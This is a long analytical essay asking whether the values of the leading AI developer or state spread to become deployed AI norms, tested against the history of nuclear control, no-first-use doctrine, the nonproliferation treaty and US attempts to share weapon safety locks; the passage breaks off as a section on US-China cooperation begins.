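# Do the values of the leading AI developer become the norms of deployed AI?

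## The claim that the leader sets the norms, and how to test it

Many governments and AI companies believe that whoever leads in AI will set the ethical norms for its use everywhere. American officials give this as a reason to outpace China, and AI companies give it as a reason for governments to help them stay ahead. People earlier believed versions of this about nuclear weapons, the internet, encryption and surveillance equipment, and enough time has passed to see what other countries did in those cases.

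The claim that the leader sets the norms matters to anyone who wants an alignment standard to take hold outside the company or country that wrote it. An alignment standard is a requirement or shared practice meant to make AI systems behave as intended and stay correctable, whoever builds them. If a leader's values spread by themselves, whoever writes such a standard should mostly work on getting ahead in AI development. Otherwise, being ahead may help much less than it seems to.

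Here, a leader is the state or firm with the most capable version of a technology. An adopter is a state, firm or developer that uses or builds on technology someone else made. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should use a technology, one that actors follow or feel they must justify breaking. A deployed norm is what systems in use do, and what their operators let them do, whatever their makers profess. A leader's value propagates when it becomes a deployed norm of others because the leader held it. If two countries forbid something out of the same fear, nothing has propagated, even if one of them forbade it first.

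### What the proponents wrote

The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, an op-ed published in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024, he wrote that leadership in AI is not just a matter of exporting technology: "it's about exporting the values that the technology upholds." He saw a choice between a global AI that the United States and its allies advance and one that authoritarian states use to entrench themselves, with "no third option" (quoted at length in Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, 2024). Altman wanted better security at AI firms, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and a global body to set norms. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reported that the suggested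 models for this body were the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

Altman returned to the theme in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his central proposal, a US-led forum that would set standards, assess AI systems' capabilities and risks, and give access to the countries and firms that take part and "follow the rules". Two weeks later OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged the country to use its "innovation lead in support of democratic AI". But the tone had shifted since 2024. Altman's new op-ed also said that people everywhere should "determine for themselves how best to use" AI, which is hard to reconcile with exporting values.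 If adopters do decide for themselves, the leader's values reach them only through the forum's rules.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states the claim most bluntly: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". On the day the plan was released in July, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14320* (2025), which promotes AI exports so that other countries will adopt American "standards, and governance models" along with the technology.

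Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the fullest argument for this claim, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. *2028* argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms" for it, and describes two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls on advanced chips and holds a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and democracies set the norms. In the other, Chinese developers stay a few months behind or draw level, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

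Several arguments support this claim. Whoever builds a system first decides how to use it before anyone else has one. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find and chain together software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. A comfortable lead also reduces the pressure to skip safety testing and gives the US government leverage in negotiations with China. It attracts partners too, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that writes the rules. These arguments share a fear that losing the lead would make repression easier, because repression has always needed human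 enforcers and powerful AI may remove that limit.

Most of these serious considerations concern what the leader does with its lead. Mythos Preview went to defenders first because Anthropic chose to do that, which didn't require any other developer to share its values. Only the argument about partners and coalitions is about how the leader's values spread to others, and it is the least developed.

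The proponents also stand to gain if governments believe them. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (July 2026) points out that exporting American AI to friendly states fairly describes OpenAI's market, and that Anthropic benefits when chips are scarce and few companies are at the frontier. These interests are a reason to check the argument, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

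### Which leader, and leading in what

The three versions of the claim define the leader differently. For Anthropic, it is the political system where the most capable models originate. For the White House, it is the country with the largest ecosystem, which depends as much on customers as on capability. For Altman, in 2024, it is a coalition that leads in models and must then export them.

A developer can lead in capability without leading in adoption. Anthropic itself separates four fronts of competition: the intelligence of models, their domestic adoption, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first but calls it insufficient. In its second scenario, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones but win much of the developing world because they are cheap and customers can run them on their own premises. Anthropic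 understates the importance of this concession. If a slightly inferior model can spread norms abroad because it is cheap, then norms spread through distribution, and capability matters only so far as it wins customers.

Sources disagree about the current adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic reports that businesses adopt them less than closed frontier models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. A hosted model runs on servers that its maker controls or licenses, so the maker can set terms, update it and cut users off. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, sees cheap Chinese open models gaining ground internationally. Both may be right, since Anthropic is describing businesses and Drexel is describing the world at large.

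A leading state is also different from a leading firm. The United States leads in AI as a state, but its firms do not share one set of values. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that within two days in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for the widest possible access, and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories called for international tools to slow development. State and firm also do not always agree on who should decide. Reece (2026) quotes Altman in the Financial Times as saying that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Anyone who claims that "the leader's values" spread therefore has to specify which state's or firm's values they mean.

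### Three models of how values follow power

Proponents rarely explain how the leader's values become norms. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, June 2026) sorts the possibilities into three models.

Under breakaway dominance, a country that masters AI well ahead of its rivals gains so much general power that its culture and institutions spread in its wake, as Britain's did with the steam engine. Nobody has to plan for values, because they follow from winning. Drexel doubts that either side will get such a lead. Chinese laboratories trail by months at a fraction of the cost, and the American nuclear monopoly, which many of the bomb's makers expected to last, was over in four years. (Some forecasters expect AI that improves itself to open a gap no rival could close, and on that view the older cases are poor guides.)

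The second model is encoded values, in which values are built into a product, by design or by habit, and spread with it. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel finds nothing as deliberate in the United States, and argues that American products may erode democratic values more than they spread them, through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation. He writes of the internet that "technology neither establishes nor preserves values passively."

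The third is emergent control regimes, the rules and institutions that rival powers build up over decades because each finds them useful. Drexel's precedent is the nuclear treaties, which nobody could have predicted in 1945 and which did not simply reflect what Washington wanted. Drexel still thinks a leader can benefit from drafting first, and cites the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI as a start.

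Drexel regards the three models as compatible, which seems right for setting policy, but their differences matter for testing the claim. A lead is enough to set the norms only under breakaway dominance. Under encoded values, the result depends on who adopts the product and whether they modify it. Under control regimes, the norms are negotiated, and the leader has a strong bargaining position and gets part of what it wanted. Altman's export of values belongs to the encoded-values model and the 2026 forum to the control-regime model, so even the claim's best-known proponent has been relying on something besides the lead.

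### Five routes

It helps to be more concrete about the ways a value could get from a leader to everyone else. There are at least five.

Built-in design is the most direct way for the leader to set norms. The maker sets a default, and adopters inherit it unless they change it. The White House has this in mind when it asks for leading open models "founded on American values". But publishing a model's weights also lets any user remove what the maker built in. Anthropic makes this point about the safeguards in Chinese open models, and it applies equally to American ones.

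A leader can also supply only those who accept its rules. Altman's forum works this way, as would the investment fund proposed in the 2024 op-ed, which would be open to countries that commit to "democratic AI protocols". The White House wants export packages that meet American security requirements, and is considering secondary tariffs on allies who sell what the United States withholds. Such conditions work only while no one else offers an acceptable substitute. The White House acknowledges this in its plan, warning that countries the United States fails to supply will turn to its rivals.

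In market-access rule-setting, often called the Brussels effect, a jurisdiction with a large market requires foreign firms to follow its rules if they want to sell there. European privacy law is the usual example. This power comes from the size of the market, so a jurisdiction can have it while lagging badly in the technology. A leader may also be a big buyer. The Action Plan would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias", and a developer who wants those contracts may find it simplest to sell the same model to everyone.

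Decades of research in international relations give only partial support to the claim that others imitate a leader without being pressured. In their 1990 article *Socialization and Hegemonic Power*, G. John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan studied American diplomacy after both world wars and British rule in India and Egypt. They found that a dominant state can change what foreign elites believe through persuasion, through inducements that elites later justify to themselves, or by rebuilding another country's institutions. Material power usually accompanied the persuasion, and beliefs changed mainly after wars and political crises, when elites were looking for new ideas, a situation few of today's AI adopters are in.

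Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes norms as starting instead with committed advocates, called norm entrepreneurs, who persuade a first group of states. The tipping point comes when roughly a third of states have joined, and others then follow quickly because they want legitimacy and esteem. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm. Some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them, and a technological leader will often be one of these. But the entrepreneurs don't need to be powerful. The ban on anti-personnel landmines, one of the article's cases, spread without the United States joining it.

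Amitav Acharya's 2004 article *How Ideas Spread* examines how governments reshape norms that come from elsewhere, a process he calls localisation. Southeast Asian governments adopted cooperative security after reshaping it to fit their informal, non-intrusive diplomacy, but rejected humanitarian intervention because they could not make it fit. An adopter can therefore use a leader's vocabulary for a very different practice, and a count of signatures would miss the difference.

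The fifth route is through standards bodies, where engineers and officials agree on technical specifications that firms and regulators later refer to. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's seat on the international committee for AI standards and in a consortium that the American standards agency runs. Leaders bring expertise and staff to such bodies, but rivals attend too. The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes Chinese ambitions to build alternative institutions. Standards may also lack enforcement. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a common framework in June 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that they should accept it only with enforcement.

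### The chain the claim requires

Whatever the route, five things have to happen. Suppose the leading developer believes AI should never help police identify peaceful protesters from photographs.

1. The leader has a settled value. It holds this view firmly, and will still hold it after the next election or change of management.
2. The value enters the product or rule. The model refuses such requests, or the export licence forbids them.
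3. Others adopt that product or rule. Foreign police forces buy this system and not a rival's.
4. They leave the value in place. Nobody retrains the model or ignores the licence.
5. It becomes expected behaviour. A police force that did identify protesters this way would feel it had to explain itself.

If each link has a probability of 0.8, which is generous for some of them, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The claim as a whole would then be more likely false than true, even though each link is plausible.

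The 0.8 is made up, and multiplying is only right if each figure is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones held. People tend to estimate each link separately, but the links are not independent. A leader that cares deeply about a value is more likely both to build it in and to punish adopters who remove it, which raises the true figure above 0.33. Other dependencies lower it. A strict refusal strengthens the second link but may lead the police force to choose another supplier, and open weights make both adoption and removal easier. If each link taken alone has a 0.8 chance of holding and nothing else is known, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

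Several routes at once would raise the figure, since only one needs to succeed. All of them share at least the first link, because the leader must hold a value before any route can spread it. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.52 with two routes and 0.64 with three, and it can't exceed 0.8 with any number. Real routes are less independent than that, because a cheap rival supplier weakens both built-in design and conditions on supply.

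The first link deserves more doubt than it usually gets. The Action Plan directs the American standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework for managing AI risk that the agency published only in 2023. An adopter that built the 2023 framework into its own rules would now be following values the leader has dropped.

### Four questions for each case

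The chain suggests looking for two things, in both the historical record and AI: what the leader wanted and what others came to do. The best evidence of what the leader wanted is what it wrote or paid for at the time, since governments often claim later that they had always intended whatever happened. Because the second question is about deployed norms, signatures and published principles are weak evidence unless conduct followed.

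The hardest of the four questions is whether adopters would have done the same thing without the leader. Answering it separates the leader's influence from coincidence. Nobody can rerun history, but it helps to ask whether adopters with close ties to the leader behaved differently from those without, whether the practice appeared before the leader promoted it, and what reasons adopters gave in private. If every state or firm had its own motive to do the same thing, the leader deserves little of the credit.

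The test also has to check whether the leader followed its own rule. A leader that breaks its rule gives others an excuse to do the same. It also makes the test harder to interpret, because adopters may be copying what the leader did rather than what it professed. For example, if a country calls for restraint in surveillance while its companies sell surveillance cameras abroad, the sales may influence other countries more than the stated value does.

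## What the first nuclear power wanted and what other states adopted

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It also had the world's largest economy at the end of the war. If being ahead were enough to set norms, the United States should have been able to set them then. The leader in this case is a state, and its officials left good records of what they wanted.

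*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how American proposals for international control of atomic energy kept changing between 1944 and 1946. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, suggested sharing scientific information first, then starting inspections, and finally converting the American bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes took up a version of this plan after he found that having the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviets. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspection alone could not work, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants across many countries so that no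 country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the agency but gave it a smaller role and added punishments. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, sets out the terms.

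The agency would own or manage all activities that threatened world security, and license and inspect the rest. Its staff would have free access to every country, partly to survey uranium and thorium. Only the agency could lawfully do dangerous work, which would make inspection easier because any such work found elsewhere would prove a violation. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or obstructing the agency. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

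Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, an August 1946 newspaper report archived by Papers Past, Gromyko argues that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no country had the right to insist on its own plan or nothing.

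The veto took up much of the argument but probably mattered least. Critics of Baruch, including Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it anyway, even by going to war. The order of the steps was a bigger problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and reveal its uranium reserves near the beginning, while the United States gave up little until near the end. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before Washington decided whether to keep playing. The Soviet plan was lopsided in the other direction, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

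The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the proposals still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The norm could not achieve its purpose without the Soviet Union, the only country that had not agreed to it and could build a bomb soon.

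Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces his correspondence with his foreign minister, Molotov, which shows that American criticism changed the Soviet Union's stated position. In November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking that position because it left out international control. He proposed adding permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. The bomb programme continued, and Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

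American officials were half-hearted too. Some saw the bomb as "the winning weapon". Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was almost exactly right. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, doubted that the Soviets had the uranium or the industry to do so. Officials who believed him had little reason to trade away the monopoly while it was still valuable.

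Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. That seems right, although they had far better evidence about the American side than the Soviet side. America's nuclear monopoly was one of the causes, because it made the bomb more attractive to Stalin and gave Washington an advantage to lose. The plan is a severe test of the claim that the leader sets the norms, since it would have required every other state to forgo a weapon that had just proved decisive. A less demanding norm might have had a better chance of being adopted.

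### Who kept the option of first use

A state that keeps the option of first use reserves the right to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does, while a no-first-use pledge gives up that right. The first nuclear power had a clear and lasting position on first use, so it is fairly easy to see which states followed it.

| State | Official position | Military position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and NATO | Have kept the option since the 1950s. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the Biden administration considered no first use and rejected it as too risky. | Feared larger Soviet conventional forces in Europe during the Cold War. The United States still has distant allies to defend. |
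| China | Pledged on the day of its first test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. | Had a very large army and almost no nuclear weapons. |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Pledged no first use in 1982. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. | Had strong conventional forces in 1982 and weak ones in 1993. |
| India | Stated in 2003 that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, but kept the option of answering a major biological or chemical attack. | Has larger conventional forces than Pakistan. |
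| Pakistan | Officials have consistently refused to pledge no first use. | Has smaller conventional forces than India and less territory to fall back on. |

Most of the table is better explained by each state's view of its own forces than by imitation of the United States. States that expected to lose a conventional war kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, while those that expected to win could renounce it. China and India would have kept the option if they had been copying the United States. Russia is the most useful case because its doctrine changed soon after its forces collapsed, while American doctrine stayed much the same.

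China fits this pattern less well, since in 1964 it was weaker than the United States in almost every way. But it had only a handful of bombs, so striking a superpower first would have been close to suicide, and China gave up little by pledging not to do so. The pledge also won it credit with governments that disliked both superpowers. The Chinese government said at the time that it had built the bomb to protect itself against American nuclear threats, so the United States had certainly influenced China, although China was hardly following its example.

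The United States kept the option of using nuclear weapons first after 1991, even though it no longer feared losing a conventional war. Its allies are a large part of the reason. Several of them, including Britain and Japan, lobbied the Biden administration against a no-first-use pledge because they thought it would weaken American protection. In that case, the adopting states limited the leader's policy.

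Pakistan comes closest to having copied American policy. Its strategists have cited NATO's Cold War posture as a precedent for threatening nuclear use against a larger army, but they would probably have wanted the policy without that precedent. Britain and France also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, but they faced the same Soviet army as the United States, so their choice isn't clear evidence of American influence. France kept the option even after it left NATO's military command in 1966.

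Conduct did not always match these declarations. East German archives later revealed that Warsaw Pact exercises, some in the 1980s, rehearsed early nuclear strikes. China's pledge has been more credible because for decades China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, an arrangement poorly suited to striking first.

### The norm against using nuclear weapons

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945. Many scholars think a norm against using them helps explain this. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the fullest case for this view, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) and *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that the norm arose in the decades after 1945, largely against the wishes of American officials.

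The Eisenhower administration wanted to defend Europe and Asia cheaply, and a stigma on its main weapon made that harder. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around atomic weapons. Under a council policy paper that October, the United States would treat nuclear weapons in a war as no less available than other munitions. Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them just as one would use a bullet.

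In Tannenwald's account, the pressure against using nuclear weapons came from outside the US government. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and set off protests in many countries. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing. The Soviet Union encouraged the peace movement for its own purposes. At the UN, non-nuclear states used their numbers to pass a 1961 General Assembly resolution declaring the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity and a violation of the UN Charter. The vote was 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. None of this was binding, but it made using the bomb politically harder, and each war in which the United States did not use it made later use harder to justify.

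Tannenwald uses evidence from inside the government to argue that the reasons for restraint changed. During the Korean War, American officials worried about allied and public opinion mostly as an obstacle to using nuclear weapons. By the 1991 war with Iraq, they hardly considered using them at all. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation can't fully explain the restraint. It is harder to rule out that nuclear weapons were not much use in those wars, or that officials feared Soviet or Chinese involvement. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers to call the practice a tradition, which rests partly on states' concern for their reputations and is easier to break than a taboo.

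Other sceptics surveyed the American public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a national sample a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the United States had to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike. Both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success in every version of the story, and the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and just over half did when it was twice as likely to work. Respondents who opposed nuclear use mostly worried about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States.

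Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a harsher scenario, in which Iran had attacked an American ship and the war that followed had stalled. The United States could fight on to Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, the country's second-largest city. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. In another version, conventional bombing would kill the same 100,000 civilians, and about 67% preferred that to a ground assault. The difference of about 11 points isn't large, and it gives a rough measure of how much respondents cared that the weapon was nuclear.

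These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, but weaker evidence about what restrains governments. Answering a survey has no real consequences, and a president would also hear from allies, generals and lawyers. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran survey for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that answers depended partly on whether the survey prompted people to think about law and ethics. A norm may also work by keeping leaders from considering nuclear use at all, and the experiments presented it to respondents as an option.

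Either way, the norm owes little to the leader's values. If Tannenwald is right, protesters and weaker states built the norm while American officials tried to get rid of it. If the sceptics are right, the American public barely holds the value that the United States would have had to spread. The leader's conduct mattered more. Whatever the reasons for it, decades of American restraint gave other nuclear states a practice to follow, the same precedent that Press, Sagan and Valentino's respondents were afraid of breaking. Other states have since defended the norm themselves. In November 2022, after Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, G20 leaders, including those of China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

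### Non-proliferation, the leader's best case

American influence is much clearer in efforts to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five countries that had tested one before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and nearly every state has joined the treaty.

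But Ireland, not the United States, first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, at the UN in 1958. The United States was wary at first because it wanted to be able to share nuclear weapons within NATO. American officials became much more interested in a ban after China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, but it would not sign one while the United States was planning a joint NATO nuclear fleet. The United States dropped that plan, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank.

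Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), describe the nonproliferation regime as the superpowers working together to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, with each making its own allies comply. The United States had failed to get the Baruch Plan when it had a nuclear monopoly, but it got the NPT when it had a nuclear-armed rival. The NPT was easier to get because it let the Soviet Union keep its bombs and benefited both superpowers.

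The other states bargained and obtained the promises on disarmament and peaceful technology, along with a conference every five years to review progress. Some states, including Italy and West Germany, objected to a permanent treaty, so its first term was 25 years. Members extended it indefinitely only in 1995.

Promises did not dissuade every ally, so the United States also applied pressure. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) shows how it used West Germany's dependence on American troops to get it to give up its nuclear ambitions. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and it intervened repeatedly against Taiwan's programme. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that after American law began to threaten sanctions in the late 1970s, the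 countries that still started weapons programmes were mostly ones that did not depend on the United States. This difference between countries with and without close ties is much better evidence of American influence than the number of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many members never wanted a bomb.

The method of checking compliance also changed. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman has held up as a model for AI. Drexel notes that the speech also forced the Soviets to compete, at high cost, in building reactors for other countries. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had wanted an international agency to own the world's uranium. The IAEA instead inspects plants that belong to others, a method the group's 1946 report had rejected, according to the own history of Y-12, the American weapons plant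 in Tennessee. States accepted inspectors, but would probably never have accepted the loss of their nuclear industries.

Export controls followed a failure. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, then began meeting as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for sales. This worked because few countries could make the equipment and nearly all of them joined. It also depended on the leader, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had never signed the NPT. China later used the exemption to defend its own reactor sales to Pakistan. (The United States has also shared safety devices with some nuclear states, a different sort of influence.)

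### Arms control in 2026

The NPT has lasted, but the nuclear powers are keeping their side of the bargain poorly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned this down, his administration called for a new agreement that includes China, and no negotiations are under way with Russia or China.

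The NPT review conference in May also failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had each broken down over a single regional issue too. The treaty still binds its members after a failed conference, but it becomes harder to persuade non-nuclear states that the promise of disarmament means anything.

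On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, so the first nuclear power and its main rival wrote it together. The three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no cuts.

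The Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to begin by freezing the size of their nuclear forces. China will be hard to convince. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A country that is behind has good reason to suspect that a limit would keep it behind. Molotov made a similar complaint in 1946, when he condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

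## Sharing safety locks for nuclear weapons

A country gives up much less by putting safety locks on its nuclear weapons than by accepting a limit on how many it may have. A lock stops thieves and disobedient officers from setting off a weapon, but the government can still use it. Rival countries benefit too, because they are the likely targets. If a leading state can pass any norm on to its rivals, this one should be easy to pass on. Since the 1960s American officials have wanted to share such safeguards with Moscow, Beijing and Islamabad, but they have succeeded only with Moscow.

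### How the locks work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. American interest in PALs grew after an inspection of NATO bases in Europe around 1960. The inspectors, who included the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew, found allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one airfield the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

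The earliest PALs were combination locks with three or four digits. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, and others covered the arming controls. Any competent engineer could understand the design, and a thief with tools and enough time could probably defeat it. Later PALs sit deep inside the weapon and interrupt circuits it needs to arm. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon. Designers have to fit these later locks to the particular warhead. An engineer who helps another country do so will learn a good deal about that country's weapons, and may reveal how their own country's weapons work.

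An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real attack. The simplest version is a pressure switch that closes at a certain altitude. A more complex one, in a missile warhead, responds only to strong acceleration followed by free fall and then deceleration. Thieves who stole the warhead without the missile could not reproduce that sequence.

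In modern American weapons, the sensor controls one of two "strong links", switches that shield the firing system from stray electricity. An operator's coded signal controls the other. Each should fail in no more than one in a thousand accidents, so the chance that both fail is about one in a million if the two fail independently. According to Sandia Lab News (2013), engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, designed the first strong links in the 1960s, and workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. A foreign engineer with only the drawings might struggle to make a reliable strong link.

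The United States was slow to adopt its own locks. The armed forces resisted them at first. In 1974, when two NATO allies were close to war, the defense secretary learned that many smaller American weapons still had no PALs. As late as 1981, about half of American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks. American officials were recommending to their rivals a practice that their own forces had only partly adopted.

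### Four attempts to share them

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied four of these attempts in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using interviews and archives. He found that American officials favoured sharing in all four cases, but the outcomes differed.

| Recipient | Methods | Outcome | Contact between weapons scientists | Political and legal obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
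| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared | Very little | Cold War hostility, though officials could pass on the idea without revealing designs |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld | Regular visits, but no joint work on warhead safety | Fear of espionage |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Very little | Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Frequent joint work from 1992 | Low, because Washington feared that Russia would lose control of its weapons |

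Ding attributes the differences to the complexity of the safeguard. A government can pass on a simple method by describing it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, talked about PALs in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. Soviet engineers could have worked out the details themselves.

Complex safeguards also require tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a 1995 article and found that the designers relied heavily on judgement built up over years of design and testing. To pass on this knowledge, engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time on subjects that both governments keep secret, which requires mutual trust.

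The recipient also has reason to distrust a lock that a rival designed. The lock might contain a hidden weakness that the recipient's engineers might not be able to find. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American devices would include a secret "kill switch". By then, the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons. The aid included equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, which didn't require anyone to open a warhead, but the administration had decided not to share PALs.

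The United States and Russia signed an agreement in December 1994 that let warhead engineers exchange technical information on safety and security. By then their weapons scientists had met many times, and as early as 1988 they had jointly measured each other's nuclear tests.

### Did trust or politics decide it?

The main rival explanation is that sharing fails when it is too damaging politically or seems likely to help the recipient build better weapons. China is the best case for comparing the two explanations because a former director of Los Alamos has recently described what happened there. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) covers more than forty years of contact, much of which he arranged.

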